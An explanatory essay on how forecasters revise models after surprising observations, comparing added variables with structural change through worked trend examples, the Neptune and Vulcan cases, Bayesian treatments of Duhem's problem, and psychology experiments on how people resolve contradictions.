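# How forecasters revise models after surprising events: adding variables or changing the structure

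## What is the difference between adding a variable and restructuring a model?

A forecasting model is a set of assumptions used to predict future events from what is known today. Central banks use models to forecast inflation, astronomers use them to forecast the positions of planets, and political analysts use them too, often without writing them down. All of them are sometimes surprised by an outcome to which their model gave a low probability. The outcome may have been bad luck, in which case the model can stay as it is. A forecaster who thinks the model left something out will add a variable, while one who thinks it misrepresents how the process works will restructure it. Both changes can fit the surprising observation perfectly and still give very different forecasts of the next one.

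A model forecasts a quantity, called the target, from a set of variables. Relations connect the variables to the target and to one another, and parameters are the numbers in those relations. In *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, Draper (1995) drew the main division between structural assumptions and parameters. What a parameter means depends on the structure. For example, growth per year is a parameter of a straight line, but has no counterpart in a model where the quantity only rises and falls with the seasons.

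### One surprising reading, five responses

Take a quantity that someone records once a year on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal multiples. With logarithms to base 2, a rise of 1 means that the quantity has doubled. The record starts at 0 in year 0 and rises by 1 a year, with noise whose standard deviation is 0.3. To keep the sums easy, suppose that the readings up to year 4 lie exactly on the line. The model is then

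reading = a + b × year + noise, with a = 0 and b = 1.

The model predicts 5.0 for year 5, but the reading is 5.9, a gap of three standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, a gap at least that large in either direction occurs about once in 370 readings.

The forecaster can treat the gap as noise and leave the model unchanged, so the forecast for year 6 stays at 6.0. This can be reasonable, because someone who tracks 370 such series should expect about one gap of this size every year even if every model is correct.

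Re-estimation keeps the model's variables and relations and changes only its numerical parameters or input data. A least-squares line through all six readings has a slope of 1.13 and gives 6.6 for year 6. Because the line must also fit the earlier readings, its value for year 5 is about 5.5, still well below the reading that prompted the revision.

An intercept correction shifts the forecast by a fixed amount to offset recent errors. The model was 0.9 too low in year 5, so the forecaster adds 0.9 to its next output of 6.0 and announces 6.9. Such corrections may improve accuracy, but they don't explain what happened in year 5, so they give the forecaster no guidance on when to stop applying them.

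Adding a variable means keeping the existing relations and including one more factor that accounts for the surprise. Here the factor might be a one-off event, such as a merger or a change of law, that permanently raised the quantity. The course text *Dynamic Regression* gives the standard coding for such an event, a variable that is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards, whose coefficient measures the size of the shift. The coefficient is 0.9 and the forecast is 6.9. The intercept correction gives the same forecast, but adding the variable also gives a reason for the shift that someone can check.

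Restructuring a model changes the relations in it: the functional form, the feedbacks, the direction of cause, or the quantity used to derive the forecast. In the example, the straight line becomes a bent one, with the quantity rising by 1.9 a year since year 4, and the forecast for year 6 is 7.8.

| Response | What changes | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat as noise | Nothing | 6.0 | 7.0 |
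| Re-estimate | Slope 1.13 for all years | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Correct the intercept | 0.9 added to each forecast, no reason given | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Add a variable | One-off step of 0.9 in year 5 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| Restructure | Slope 1.9 since year 4 | 7.8 | 9.7 |

On the original scale, these differences are large. A reading of 6.0 means 64 times the starting value, 6.9 means about 119 times and 7.8 about 223 times.

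The reading of 5.9 is not enough to tell which row is right, and more sophisticated statistics would not help. *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series* (Chen and Liu, 1993) describes a procedure for detecting disturbances in a series and classifying them by type. An additive outlier affects only one reading, a level shift is permanent, and a temporary change dies away. The paper recommends a decay factor of 0.7 per period for temporary changes, which would put year 6 at 6.63 in the example. The fourth type, the innovational outlier, affects later readings according to the model's own dynamics. When the disturbance falls on the last observation, the estimated size of all four types equals the forecast error. They differ only in what they imply for later readings, and there are none yet. The same is true of a bend in the trend. In a companion article on forecasting,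 Chen and Liu (1993) suggested that this lack of information may justify combining statistical forecasts with judgement.

A reading from year 6 separates the three explanations much better. The forecasts are 6.0 for noise, 6.9 for a step and 7.8 for a bend, so each is 0.9 from the next, again three standard deviations. The separation is a little less clear than this suggests, because noise in year 5 also makes the estimated size of the step or bend uncertain. Allowing for that raises the standard deviation to about 0.42 around the step forecast and about 0.67 around the bend forecast. A reading of 6.0 would make the bend very hard to believe. A reading of 6.9 would point to the step, but it would be only 1.3 standard deviations below the bend forecast, so a careful forecaster might wait for year 7, when the step and bend forecasts are 1.8 apart.

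### Neptune and Vulcan

In the best-known pair of cases, both from astronomy, Urbain Le Verrier tried the same repair twice. Since the discovery of Uranus in 1781, its orbit had shown irregularities that Newton's theory of gravitation did not seem to allow. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) recounts that in 1845 Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently completed calculations that traced the irregularities to the pull of an unseen planet. Astronomers found the planet, Neptune, by telescope the following year. This added one body to the list to which the law of gravitation applied, without changing the law.

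Mercury's orbit also didn't fit Newton's theory. Its point nearest the Sun moved around faster than the theory implied, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, this time between Mercury and the Sun. Several astronomers reported seeing Vulcan, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it does not. The anomaly remained until Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted precisely for it by changing the relation between mass and motion, rather than adding a mass as Le Verrier had.

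Before the telescope observations came in, the two proposals looked alike. Each kept a theory with an excellent record and blamed an incomplete list of planets. Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why astronomers could not have used logic alone to tell which proposal was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* presents his argument that a hypothesis on its own implies nothing about what anyone will observe. To predict the position of Uranus on a given night from the law of gravitation, an astronomer also needs the masses and positions of the other bodies and a theory of how the telescope works. When the prediction fails, the law or at least one of the other assumptions is false, "but the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

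The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos built on this idea to describe what scientists do next. He called the theses they refuse to give up the "hard core" of a research programme, and the supporting assumptions around it a "protective belt". In forecasting, a core assumption is a belief that the forecaster protects when a prediction fails, and an auxiliary hypothesis is a supporting assumption that links the core to the prediction and can be blamed for the failure. For Le Verrier, the law of gravitation was core and the number of planets was auxiliary. Lakatos thought it reasonable to protect the core. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he held that astronomers had been right to keep Newton's theory for decades when it could not fully explain Mercury's orbit, even though the theory turned out to be wrong.

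A forecaster who explains each surprise by adding a variable might never have to stop. Lakatos illustrates this problem with an invented story in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. A newly discovered planet strays from its calculated path. A Newtonian physicist proposes that a second planet is disturbing it, one too small for any existing telescope to detect. Astronomers spend three years building a larger telescope and see nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he proposes that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Finding any of these things would have counted as a triumph for Newton's theory, but failing to find them is never treated as evidence against it.

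Duhem answered that a theory under constant repair eventually loses its simplicity, and that scientists then replace it. Lakatos objected that this leaves the decision to taste, and he proposed a stricter standard. A research programme is "progressive" if its successive versions predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and "degenerating" if they do not. The Neptune hypothesis easily meets this standard, because it specified where to point a telescope and the planet was there. The Vulcan hypothesis was equally definite, but its prediction failed. Some repairs make no such definite prediction. Late in the nineteenth century, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz rescued the theory of the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, by postulating electrical effects of exactly the size needed to cancel an awkward experimental result. Karl Popper complained, in a passage that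 Gershman quotes, that the proposal "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

The useful part of this for forecasters is that an added factor should imply something besides the surprise it was brought in to explain. If a merger caused the step in year 5, it should have a date and perhaps have left a trace in some other series. But a repair can pass this test even when the model's core assumption is false, as positing Neptune did under Newton's theory. The test can also take too long. Lakatos allowed that a programme that looks exhausted can recover, but a forecaster has to forecast year 6 before it begins. Forecasters can use probability theory to judge sooner how far each part of the model is at fault, provided they can say how credible each part was beforehand.

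### Where the line blurs

Restructuring a model can be algebraically equivalent to adding variables to it. A structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, makes a model fitted to the past go wrong, and so seems to call for restructuring. But Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, point out that whether a break occurs depends on the model as much as on the world. In their example, all the parameters of an autoregression (a model that forecasts a quantity from its own recent values) change at some date. A forecaster can define a dummy variable that is 0 up to that date and 1 afterwards, multiply it by every term in the model, and include the products as extra variables. No parameter changes in the enlarged model, so the break in the original model amounts to the omission of these variables.

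The bent trend works the same way. Let D be 0 up to year 4 and 1 from year 5, and write

reading = a + b × year + (c + d × year) × D + noise.

With a = 0, b = 1, c = −3.6 and d = 0.9, the equation gives 5.9 for year 5 and 7.8 for year 6. These forecasts are exactly the same as those from the steeper slope, and the four parameters stay constant for the whole period. Changing c to 0.9 and d to 0 gives the one-off step.

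Conversely, a missing variable can look like a break. Suppose a shop forecasts its sales from its advertising and leaves out its opening hours. While the hours stay fixed, the model works well because the intercept absorbs their effect. When the shop starts to open on Sundays, sales jump and the intercept appears to have broken. A model that included the hours would explain the jump without a change in its intercept. Clements and Hendry list this problem, the omission of a relevant variable whose average level shifts, among the sources of forecast error.

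The distinction still matters. A forecaster can use the dummy variable only after learning the date of the break, and Clements and Hendry remark that breaks are generally easier to understand in retrospect than when they happen. The dummy also doesn't identify a cause. The shop can look up its opening hours and plan them for next year, whereas D is 1 because the forecaster has decided that something changed.

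Forecasters can tell the two kinds of revision apart in practice by checking whether the old relations survive unchanged. If every old variable keeps its effect and the model gains one more influence, the forecaster has added a variable. If the old effects change, the forecaster has restructured the model, even if the software lists the change as an extra regressor. For example, another year still adds 1 after the step in year 5, but adds 1.9 after the bend. When a forecaster models a change of trend with a "ramp" variable, which starts at a given date and grows steadily from there, the old slope remains in the equation as a description of the past. SAS's *Using Predictor Variables*, a guide to forecasting software, warns that the trend before that date then has no influence on the forecasts.

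By this test, Neptune was an addition, because the Sun and the known planets still pulled on Uranus as before, while general relativity was a restructuring. Sunday opening is an addition if it only brings in more customers. If it also changes how much an advertisement increases sales, the old relation between advertising and sales no longer holds, and the shop needs a restructured model.

Whether a revision adds a variable or restructures the model depends on which relations the forecaster had in mind, so someone has to write those down first. Suppose the quantity in the trend example is the total time people spend on a website, which is the number of users multiplied by the hours each one spends there. On a logarithmic scale the two factors add. Users have doubled every year and still do, while hours per user were constant until year 4 and have since grown by a steady percentage. The forecast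 for year 6 is 7.8, the same as for the bent line, but here the forecaster has kept the old relation for users and added a factor to the model. A forecaster who discards the early data and fits a straight line to years 4 and 5 alone also gets 7.8, but only re-estimates the line and makes no claim about causes. Because all three revisions give the same forecast, telling them apart requires knowing the forecaster's reasons.

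## When does probability theory favour an added factor over a new structure?

Let h be a model's core assumption, for instance that a quantity doubles every year, and let a be the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing else affected it. If a was false, the natural repair is to add a variable for whatever else affected the quantity, but if h was false, the model needs restructuring. A failed forecast shows only that h and a are not both true. To work out how far to lower the probability of each, the forecaster has to say how credible each was beforehand.

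### Dividing the blame

Suppose h and a are independent, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the evidence rules out "h and a" and was equally likely under the other three possibilities, the rule divides the earlier probabilities of those three by their total, 0.46.

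| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| h true, a true | 0.54 | 0 |
| h true, a false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| h false, a true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| h false, a false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The core assumption falls from 0.9 to 0.78, while the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.13. The philosopher Michael Strevens published the general formula in 2001. For independent h and a it is

P(h after the failure) = P(h) × (1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a)).

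Gershman uses this formula to argue that people who keep a belief after a failed prediction may be reasoning correctly, with no wish to protect it. Under the same formula, a failed prediction can also make the core much less probable. If a had started at 0.9, the same as h, both would have fallen to 0.47.

Repeated failures are easier to follow in odds, the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each failure multiplies the odds on h by the probability that the auxiliary was false, here 0.4. The first failure lowers the odds from 9 to 3.6. Suppose the forecaster then replaces a with a new auxiliary that also has a probability of 0.6, and the next prediction fails. The odds fall to 1.44, a probability of 0.59. After a third failure they are 0.58, a probability of 0.37, so h is more likely false than true.

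It was reasonable to protect the core after the first failure, but each failure makes the core less probable, and by the third the core and the new auxiliary deserve almost equal blame. Lakatos's physicist, who explains successive failures by an unseen planet, a dust cloud and a magnetic field, is wrong to treat each failure as if it were the first. If he had given each auxiliary a probability of only 0.1, a failure would multiply the odds on h by 0.9, which is a small reduction. But he could not then have justified making confident predictions from those auxiliaries.

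The calculation assumed that the surprise was equally likely under the three surviving possibilities, which was often false. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, shows how much this matters with a nineteenth-century puzzle about the moon, which appeared to be slowly speeding up. Pierre-Simon Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for the effect, and astronomers celebrated. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, so the same observations contradicted the theory, yet astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. They blamed the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction and other effects were not changing the Earth's rotation enough to distort the moon's apparent motion.

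Dorling gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6, as in the table. But he also considered the rivals to Newton's theory. Most of them implied no speeding-up either, and he estimated that only about 2% of the probability on rivals belonged to theories that could explain the observation without an outside influence. This cuts the third row of the table by a factor of 50. The probability of Newton's theory then falls only to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary falls to 0.003.

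The result holds even when the theory starts out less credible than the auxiliary. When Dorling gave the theory a starting probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9, the theory fell only to 0.56 and the auxiliary to 0.067. When they started at 0.9 and 0.99, they fell to 0.75 and 0.165. Newton's theory kept most of its probability because its rivals failed to predict the observation. If every rival had predicted it, the same starting values of 0.9 and 0.99 would have left the theory at 0.08 and the auxiliary at 0.91.

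Dorling thought that theories in the social sciences are usually in this weaker position, because plausible rivals that predict the contrary result are easy to find. His example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. Rival theories predicted that they would rise, so Marx's followers could not protect his theory as easily. A forecaster who wants to keep a core assumption should therefore check whether a model with a different structure predicted the surprise. If one did, adding a variable to the old model is much harder to defend.

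Strevens objected that this standard Bayesian solution begs the question. A sceptic who denies that evidence can bear on one hypothesis in isolation has no reason to accept Dorling's 2%, because choosing that figure already assumes how the observation bears on the rivals to Newton's theory. Strevens therefore isolated the part of the change in probability that comes only from ruling out "h and a". His formula needs fewer contestable numbers, but it leaves out whatever else the surprise reveals. For the moon, it gives Newton's theory a probability of 0.78 instead of 0.897. Gershman thinks cases where this matters are probably rare, but they look common in forecasting, since competing models seldom give a surprising outcome the same probability.

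Critics also complain that Dorling supplied the probabilities himself, long after the event. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, recalls that the philosopher Deborah Mayo called the exercise "Dorling's Homework Problem", and he doubts that it would have impressed Lakatos. Dorling replied that the conclusion survives large changes in the inputs. It held for any probability of the auxiliary from a little below a half to about 0.99. Forecasters can do better than a historian because they can write down their probabilities before the outcome is known.

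### What a flexible factor costs

Blaming an auxiliary assumption for a failed forecast establishes only that the model left something out. To forecast again, the forecaster has to identify the missing factor and estimate its effect, and often the only evidence of the effect's size is the surprising reading. A variable whose coefficient can take any value will fit any single reading perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence for that variable.

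The marginal likelihood takes this into account. It is the probability a model gave to the data, averaged over all the parameter values it allowed beforehand. For a model M with parameters θ,

P(data | M) = ∫ P(data | θ, M) × p(θ | M) dθ,

where p(θ | M) measures how credible each value was before the data arrived. If one model's marginal likelihood is five times another's, the data multiply the odds between them by five.

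In the earlier yearly series, with noise of 0.3, the reading in year 5 was 5.9 instead of the predicted 5.0. One model adds a permanent step, with all sizes from −4.5 to 4.5 equally likely beforehand. Another bends the trend from year 4, with all increases in the yearly rise from 0 to 1.8 equally likely. A step of 0.9 or a bend of 0.9 a year fits the reading exactly. But the step model's probability is spread over a range five times as wide, so values near 0.9 have a fifth of the probability they have in the bend model. The marginal likelihoods are 0.11 for the step and 0.55 for the bend.

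Suppose the forecaster knew of a merger planned for year 5 and had calculated from the companies' accounts that it would raise the reading by between 0.8 and 1.0. This model also adds a step, but it predicts the step's size much more precisely, and its marginal likelihood is 1.31. The table shows how all the models compare if the next two readings are 6.9 and 7.9, as a step of 0.9 would imply. The entries are probability densities, which can exceed 1, so only the ratios within a column matter.

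| Model | Change allowed beforehand | Year 5 | Years 5 and 6 | Years 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 0.015 | 0.0002 | 0.000003 |
| Flexible step | −4.5 to 4.5, once | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Bend | 0 to 1.8 a year | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Merger | 0.8 to 1.0, once | 1.31 | 1.71 | 2.23 |

The marginal likelihood favours the bend over the flexible step by five to one after year 5, but by only 1.3 to one after year 6. After year 7 it favours the flexible step by three to one. It can change this quickly because it multiplies the probability the model gave to the first reading by the probability it gave to the second after learning from the first, and so on. A flexible model scores worse at first because of its flexibility, but it can make up the difference by forecasting later readings well.

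The penalty is calculated the same way whether the forecaster adds a variable or restructures the model. The bend would have lost its early lead if it had been free to take any slope from −4.5 to 4.5. New structures often have several free parameters, so a single well-understood variable may be favoured over them. The penalty also depends on ranges that can be hard to justify. Doubling the range of the step halves its marginal likelihood but leaves its forecasts practically the same.

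A forecaster gains nothing by looking at the reading of 5.9 first and then restricting the step to between 0.8 and 1.0. The range from −4.5 to 4.5 contains 45 intervals of that width, and before the reading the forecaster had no reason to prefer this one. The restricted model therefore gets only a forty-fifth of the step model's earlier probability, which more than cancels the apparent gain shown in the table. FitzGerald and Lorentz similarly fitted an assumption to a known result to save the ether.

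On Gershman's account, "ad hoc" is only a label for hypotheses that were improbable beforehand but make the surprising event probable. Probability theory has no separate rule against them. Some are worth believing, depending on both probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *An Epistemic Advantage of Drawing on Well-Supported Auxiliary Hypotheses* considers a theory that predicts the evidence poorly with the best-supported auxiliary hypotheses and much better with a substitute. The substitute rescues the theory only if it is credible. If it makes the evidence a hundred times more probable but is a thousand times less credible than the original, it raises the probability that the theory gives the evidence by only a tenth of its original value.

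Probability theory quantifies Lakatos's demand for new predictions. Suppose that a merger would produce a certain pattern in the employment figures with a probability of 0.9, and that the same pattern would appear without a merger with a probability of 0.1. Finding the pattern multiplies the odds of a merger by nine, and failing to find it divides them by nine. "Something happened in year 5" implies nothing about employment, so checking those figures cannot change its odds. By the same reasoning, the discovery of Neptune strongly supported the hypothesis that predicted it, because a planet was very unlikely to turn up at the predicted place if the hypothesis was false.

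### When the explanation was not on the list

All of these calculations divide probability among hypotheses that the forecaster had already thought of. Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's starting probability, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. The rule can't be applied to a hypothesis that nobody had formulated, because such a hypothesis has no starting probability.

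An old remedy is to reserve some probability for a "catch-all", the hypothesis that the truth is something not yet on the list. Hartmann finds this unsatisfactory. The catch-all may contain any number of theories, so the forecaster doesn't know how much of its probability to give to a newly proposed one. The forecaster also doesn't know how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true, and needs that figure to update the catch-all's probability with Bayes' rule.

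The economist Pietro Ortoleva (2012) dealt with the problem in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* by letting the forecaster abandon a whole set of probabilities at once. The forecaster has a working prior, which is the set of probabilities it currently uses, and a "prior over priors", which measures how credible it finds each alternative set. It follows Bayes' rule as long as it had given the news a probability above some threshold. If the probability was below the threshold, the forecaster uses the news to update the prior over priors and adopts whichever prior is now most credible.

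Suppose the threshold is 1%, and the forecaster in the trend example gives a weight of 70% to the view that trends are steady, 20% to the view that steps are common, and 10% to the view that bends are common. A reading of 5.9 or more in year 5 had a probability of 0.135% under the steady view. Suppose it had a probability of 10% under the step view and 30% under the bend view. The probability under the steady view is below the threshold, so the forecaster updates the weights to about 2%, 39% and 59%, and switches entirely to the bend view because it now has the largest weight. Someone who had mixed all three views from the start would have kept 39% on steps and made a more moderate forecast for year 6.

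In the working-paper version, Ortoleva motivates the model partly by evidence that people overreact to news they had considered possible but unlikely. The model describes that pattern well. It is less attractive as advice, because a small difference in the probability of the news can determine whether the agent makes a routine update or changes its view completely. It also covers only part of the problem, because the bend view had to be in the prior over priors already. The agent is switching to a structure it already had, not discovering a new one.

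Economists call the discovery of new possibilities "growing awareness". In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it called reverse Bayesianism, under which a person who becomes aware of a new possibility should reduce the probabilities of all the old ones in the same proportion. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to noise and 0.4 to a step, and then thinks of a bend and gives it 0.3, should revise the other two to 0.42 and 0.28, so that noise is still one and a half times as probable as a step. The rule does not determine the 0.3 itself. In an experiment by Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann, participants did not systematically depart from the rule when the changed world kept elements of the old one.

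Keeping the old ratios makes sense when the new possibility is one more factor alongside the others, but less sense when the discovery changes what the old possibilities mean, as restructuring often does. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later developed a more general version, in which a discovery can also rule out states the person had thought possible.

The philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn propose a similar approach for statistical hypotheses, called open-minded Bayesianism. Sterkenburg and de Heide describe its main versions in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021). A "silent" forecaster assumes in every calculation that the truth is on the current list. When a new hypothesis arrives, this forecaster gives it any probability that seems right and shrinks the others in proportion. A "hybrid" forecaster reserves a fixed probability for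 the catch-all at the start. A new hypothesis must take its share from this reserve, and the forecaster then recalculates as if it had been on the list all along, so that its probability also reflects the data already seen.

Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether these forecasters learn the truth once someone has proposed it. If the true hypothesis is on the list from the start, a standard Bayesian's forecasts almost certainly approach the true probabilities. An open-minded Bayesian's forecasts do too once the true hypothesis has been proposed, provided that new hypotheses eventually stop arriving. If they never stop, neither the silent nor the hybrid forecaster is guaranteed to learn the truth, even with the true hypothesis on the list.

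The problem comes from hypotheses devised to fit past data. For example, after ten tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, someone might propose that exactly this sequence was bound to occur. The proposal gives the sequence a probability of 1, whereas the true hypothesis typically gives it about 0.04. Even if the proposal started with a probability of only 1 in 200, it would end up with more than a tenth of the total probability.

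Limiting the reserve does not solve this. In another of their examples, the coin is fair, and the first new hypothesis receives half of the reserve, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each fits the past perfectly and then makes a badly biased prediction for the next toss. Because every other hypothesis keeps losing probability as the tosses accumulate, a new one that is introduced late enough can still dominate. If the reserve began at a quarter of the total and the other hypotheses all predict even chances, the tenth new hypothesis needs to be introduced only a little over 13 tosses after the ninth to dominate. The forecasts therefore keep going wrong even though the true hypothesis is included throughout.

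Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the method by treating a new hypothesis as though it had given past observations the same probability that the forecaster did. The hypothesis can then gain only by predicting later observations. With this change and a limited reserve, the forecasts again converge on the truth. Under this rule, a forecaster revising a model after a surprise would give neither an added variable nor a new structure credit for explaining the event that prompted it.

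Refusing to credit a model for fitting data that were already known is probably too strict. General relativity would have received no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, although Einstein had not adjusted the theory to produce the right figure. The marginal likelihood counts old data, but it is reliable only if the forecaster is honest about what the new model allowed and how credible it was. The stricter rule is safer when people can invent explanations faster than data arrive to test them.

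### Changing as little as possible

Philosophers have also studied belief revision without probabilities. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents a person's opinions as a consistent set of beliefs that includes everything that follows from them. When the person learns something compatible with the set, they add it, draw the consequences and give up nothing. When the new information contradicts the set, they give up some beliefs but keep as much as they consistently can. Hartmann notes that AGM can in principle accommodate genuinely new ideas, whereas standard Bayesianism cannot.

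Logic alone does not determine which beliefs to give up. Gärdenfors and Makinson later ranked beliefs by "entrenchment", how reluctant the person is to lose each one, so that the least entrenched are given up first. A forecaster who values the core h above the auxiliary a would therefore drop a and keep h. But the ranking does not account for how repeated failures should affect confidence in h. A forecaster with a fixed ranking could keep replacing auxiliaries forever, whereas in the probabilistic calculation the probability of h had fallen to 0.37 by the third failure.

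In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow argue against what looks like the safest part of AGM, the rule that no one should give up a belief on learning something compatible with it. Suppose a bag holds either five red and five black balls, or six red and four black. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. After enough draws, the evidence justifies believing that the bag has more red balls than black, and the draw that first justifies this belief must be red. Suppose the next ball is black. This is compatible with the belief, since a bag with six red balls still yields a black one 40% of the time. Under AGM, the person should therefore keep the belief.

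This is wrong because, after a red draw and then a black one, the evidence is weaker than it was when the person still had good reason to suspend judgement. A red draw multiplies the odds on the red-heavy bag by 1.2 and a black draw multiplies them by 0.8, so one of each multiplies them by 0.96. If the odds were 18.5 before the decisive red ball, they rise to 22.2 after it and fall to about 17.8 after the black one.

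A forecaster can meet the same situation without any surprise in the technical sense. A run of readings slightly below the forecast, each quite likely, can remove the grounds for believing in a trend. A forecaster who reconsiders the model only after a dramatic miss will overlook this. Goodman and Salow recommend treating the principles of belief revision as idealisations that work for some kinds of case. Psychologists have separately tested whether people follow these principles.

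### Checking the model from outside

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi doubt that Bayesian updating should handle changes of model. In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), they use Bayes' rule to estimate a model's parameters, then test the model by simulating data from it. If the simulated data differ from the real data in some important way, they expand or replace the model, a step they regard as outside Bayesian updating. They see little sense in calculating the probability that a model is true when every candidate model is false, and they distrust marginal likelihoods because these depend so heavily on the ranges chosen for the parameters.

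In the trend example, a forecaster would simulate thousands of readings for year 5 and find that very few miss the forecast by as much as the real one did, so the model fails the check. The check does not show whether to add a step or bend the trend, and Gelman and Shalizi would not expect it to. The forecaster has to find out what happened in order to choose between them.

Their account matches what careful forecasters do, and it covers the case where the right model was not on the list. But it also lets the forecaster use the same surprise to reject the old model, design the new one and judge the new one a success. Sterkenburg and de Heide agree that no formula can replace the thought that goes into building a model, but they reply, in effect, that calculation can resume as soon as someone proposes a new hypothesis. Their counterexamples show that how it resumes can determine whether the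 forecaster ever reaches the truth.

Bayesians also object that changing models in a way that breaks Bayes' rule makes a person exploitable. Someone could offer them a set of bets, each acceptable when they take it, that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, accepts that replacing a model after it fails a test violates the rule, but shows that the guaranteed losses stay small if such replacements are rare. This result offers no such assurance for a forecaster who replaces the model after every surprise. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, prove that some other ways of updating can outperform Bayes' rule when the model is wrong.

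## What do people change when an observation contradicts their explanation?

Psychologists who study this question let people form an explanation, present a fact that doesn't fit it, and record how they respond. Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The role of anomalous data in knowledge acquisition*, distinguished seven responses among scientists and science students. Suppose inflation comes in far above what a forecaster's model predicted. The forecaster can ignore the figure, reject it because the price survey was badly done, or say that the model was never meant to cover wartime. They can also set the figure aside until more data arrive, or reinterpret it so that it fits after all. Or they can accept it and change either something peripheral, perhaps by including energy prices, or the theory itself.

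Including energy prices adds a variable, and changing the theory restructures the model. The other five responses leave the model unchanged. Re-estimation is missing from the list, probably because the theories that students bring to a science class rarely have numerical parameters.

An earlier paper by the same psychologists, *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, supported each response with evidence from the history of science and from psychology. In 1998 they tested the list on undergraduates and added an eighth response, uncertainty about whether the data are valid. To learn how common each response is, psychologists have to give many people the same contradiction and count how many give each response.

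### Inventing a cause

Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi (2004) proposed in *Reasoning from Inconsistency to Consistency* that people understand a set of statements by imagining one situation in which all of them hold. If they can't imagine one, they conclude that the statements conflict. When an undeniable fact causes the conflict, they give up a statement they already doubted or one that clashes with the fact. They also use their knowledge of causes to explain how the conflict arose.

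An experiment that Khemlani and Johnson-Laird published in 2011 shows how much the explanation matters to people. *Domino effects in causal contradictions* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2015) describes one of its problems. Participants read the rule "If a person is bitten by a viper then that person dies". They then read that someone had been bitten by a viper and survived, and had to say what followed.

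If someone survives a viper's bite that should have been deadly, people can resolve the contradiction by giving up the rule and saying that a viper's bite is not always deadly, or by giving up the fact and saying that no viper bit this person. Participants more often said that the person had received an antidote or had been wearing heavy clothing. They also preferred these two explanations when they could compare all four.

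The antidote works like an added variable, because viper bites still kill unless someone treats them. Preferring this explanation is not obviously a mistake, because it gives a reason to check for a nearby hospital when predicting whether the next victim will survive. "A viper's bite is not always deadly" is the safer answer, since it is true if the antidote explanation is true and in many other cases, but it doesn't help with that prediction.

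People also invent causes when the facts they are given are consistent. In a problem that Johnson-Laird (2010) reports, participants were told that a pilot who falls from a plane without a parachute dies, and that this pilot did not die. When asked why not, some gave the answer that follows logically, that the pilot did not fall from a plane without a parachute. Others suggested that the pilot had landed in deep snow, that the plane had been on the ground, or that the pilot was already dead.

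People do, however, misjudge how probable such stories are. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird (2005), in *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies*, asked participants to rate explanations that consisted of a cause, its effect, or both. In the snake problem, the cause could be an antidote and the effect that the venom became harmless. Participants rated the cause and effect together as more probable than the cause alone, but they can't be, because the cause occurs whenever both occur. A forecaster who shares this tendency will overrate a detailed account of a missed forecast because it includes both a cause and its effect.

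Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, repeated the basic result with larger samples recruited online. In their first experiment, 62 people explained everyday contradictions. For example, the rule might be that worried people find it hard to concentrate, but a particular worried person concentrates easily. Of the explanations that could be classified, 83% changed or dropped the rule, often by describing a condition under which it fails, such as coping well with worry. The other 17% denied the particular fact, in this case that the person was worried.

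In the second experiment, 60 people received an explanation of this kind from a source described as trustworthy, then said which statements they would keep, discard or alter. In 86% of cases, their revisions did more than deny the fact. A third experiment, also with 60 people, used several statements about particular cases in place of each general rule, and 67% of revisions changed more statements than consistency required. The simplest problems required only one change, but participants made 2.14 on average.

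Vasileiou and colleagues call these revisions "non-minimal" because giving up a rule means losing more conclusions than giving up a single fact. They acknowledge that classical belief revision theory would allow people to give up either. The later two experiments are also weaker evidence than their percentages make them appear, because someone who has just learned from a trustworthy source that coping strategies help people concentrate has good reason to doubt the rule for every worried person on the list.

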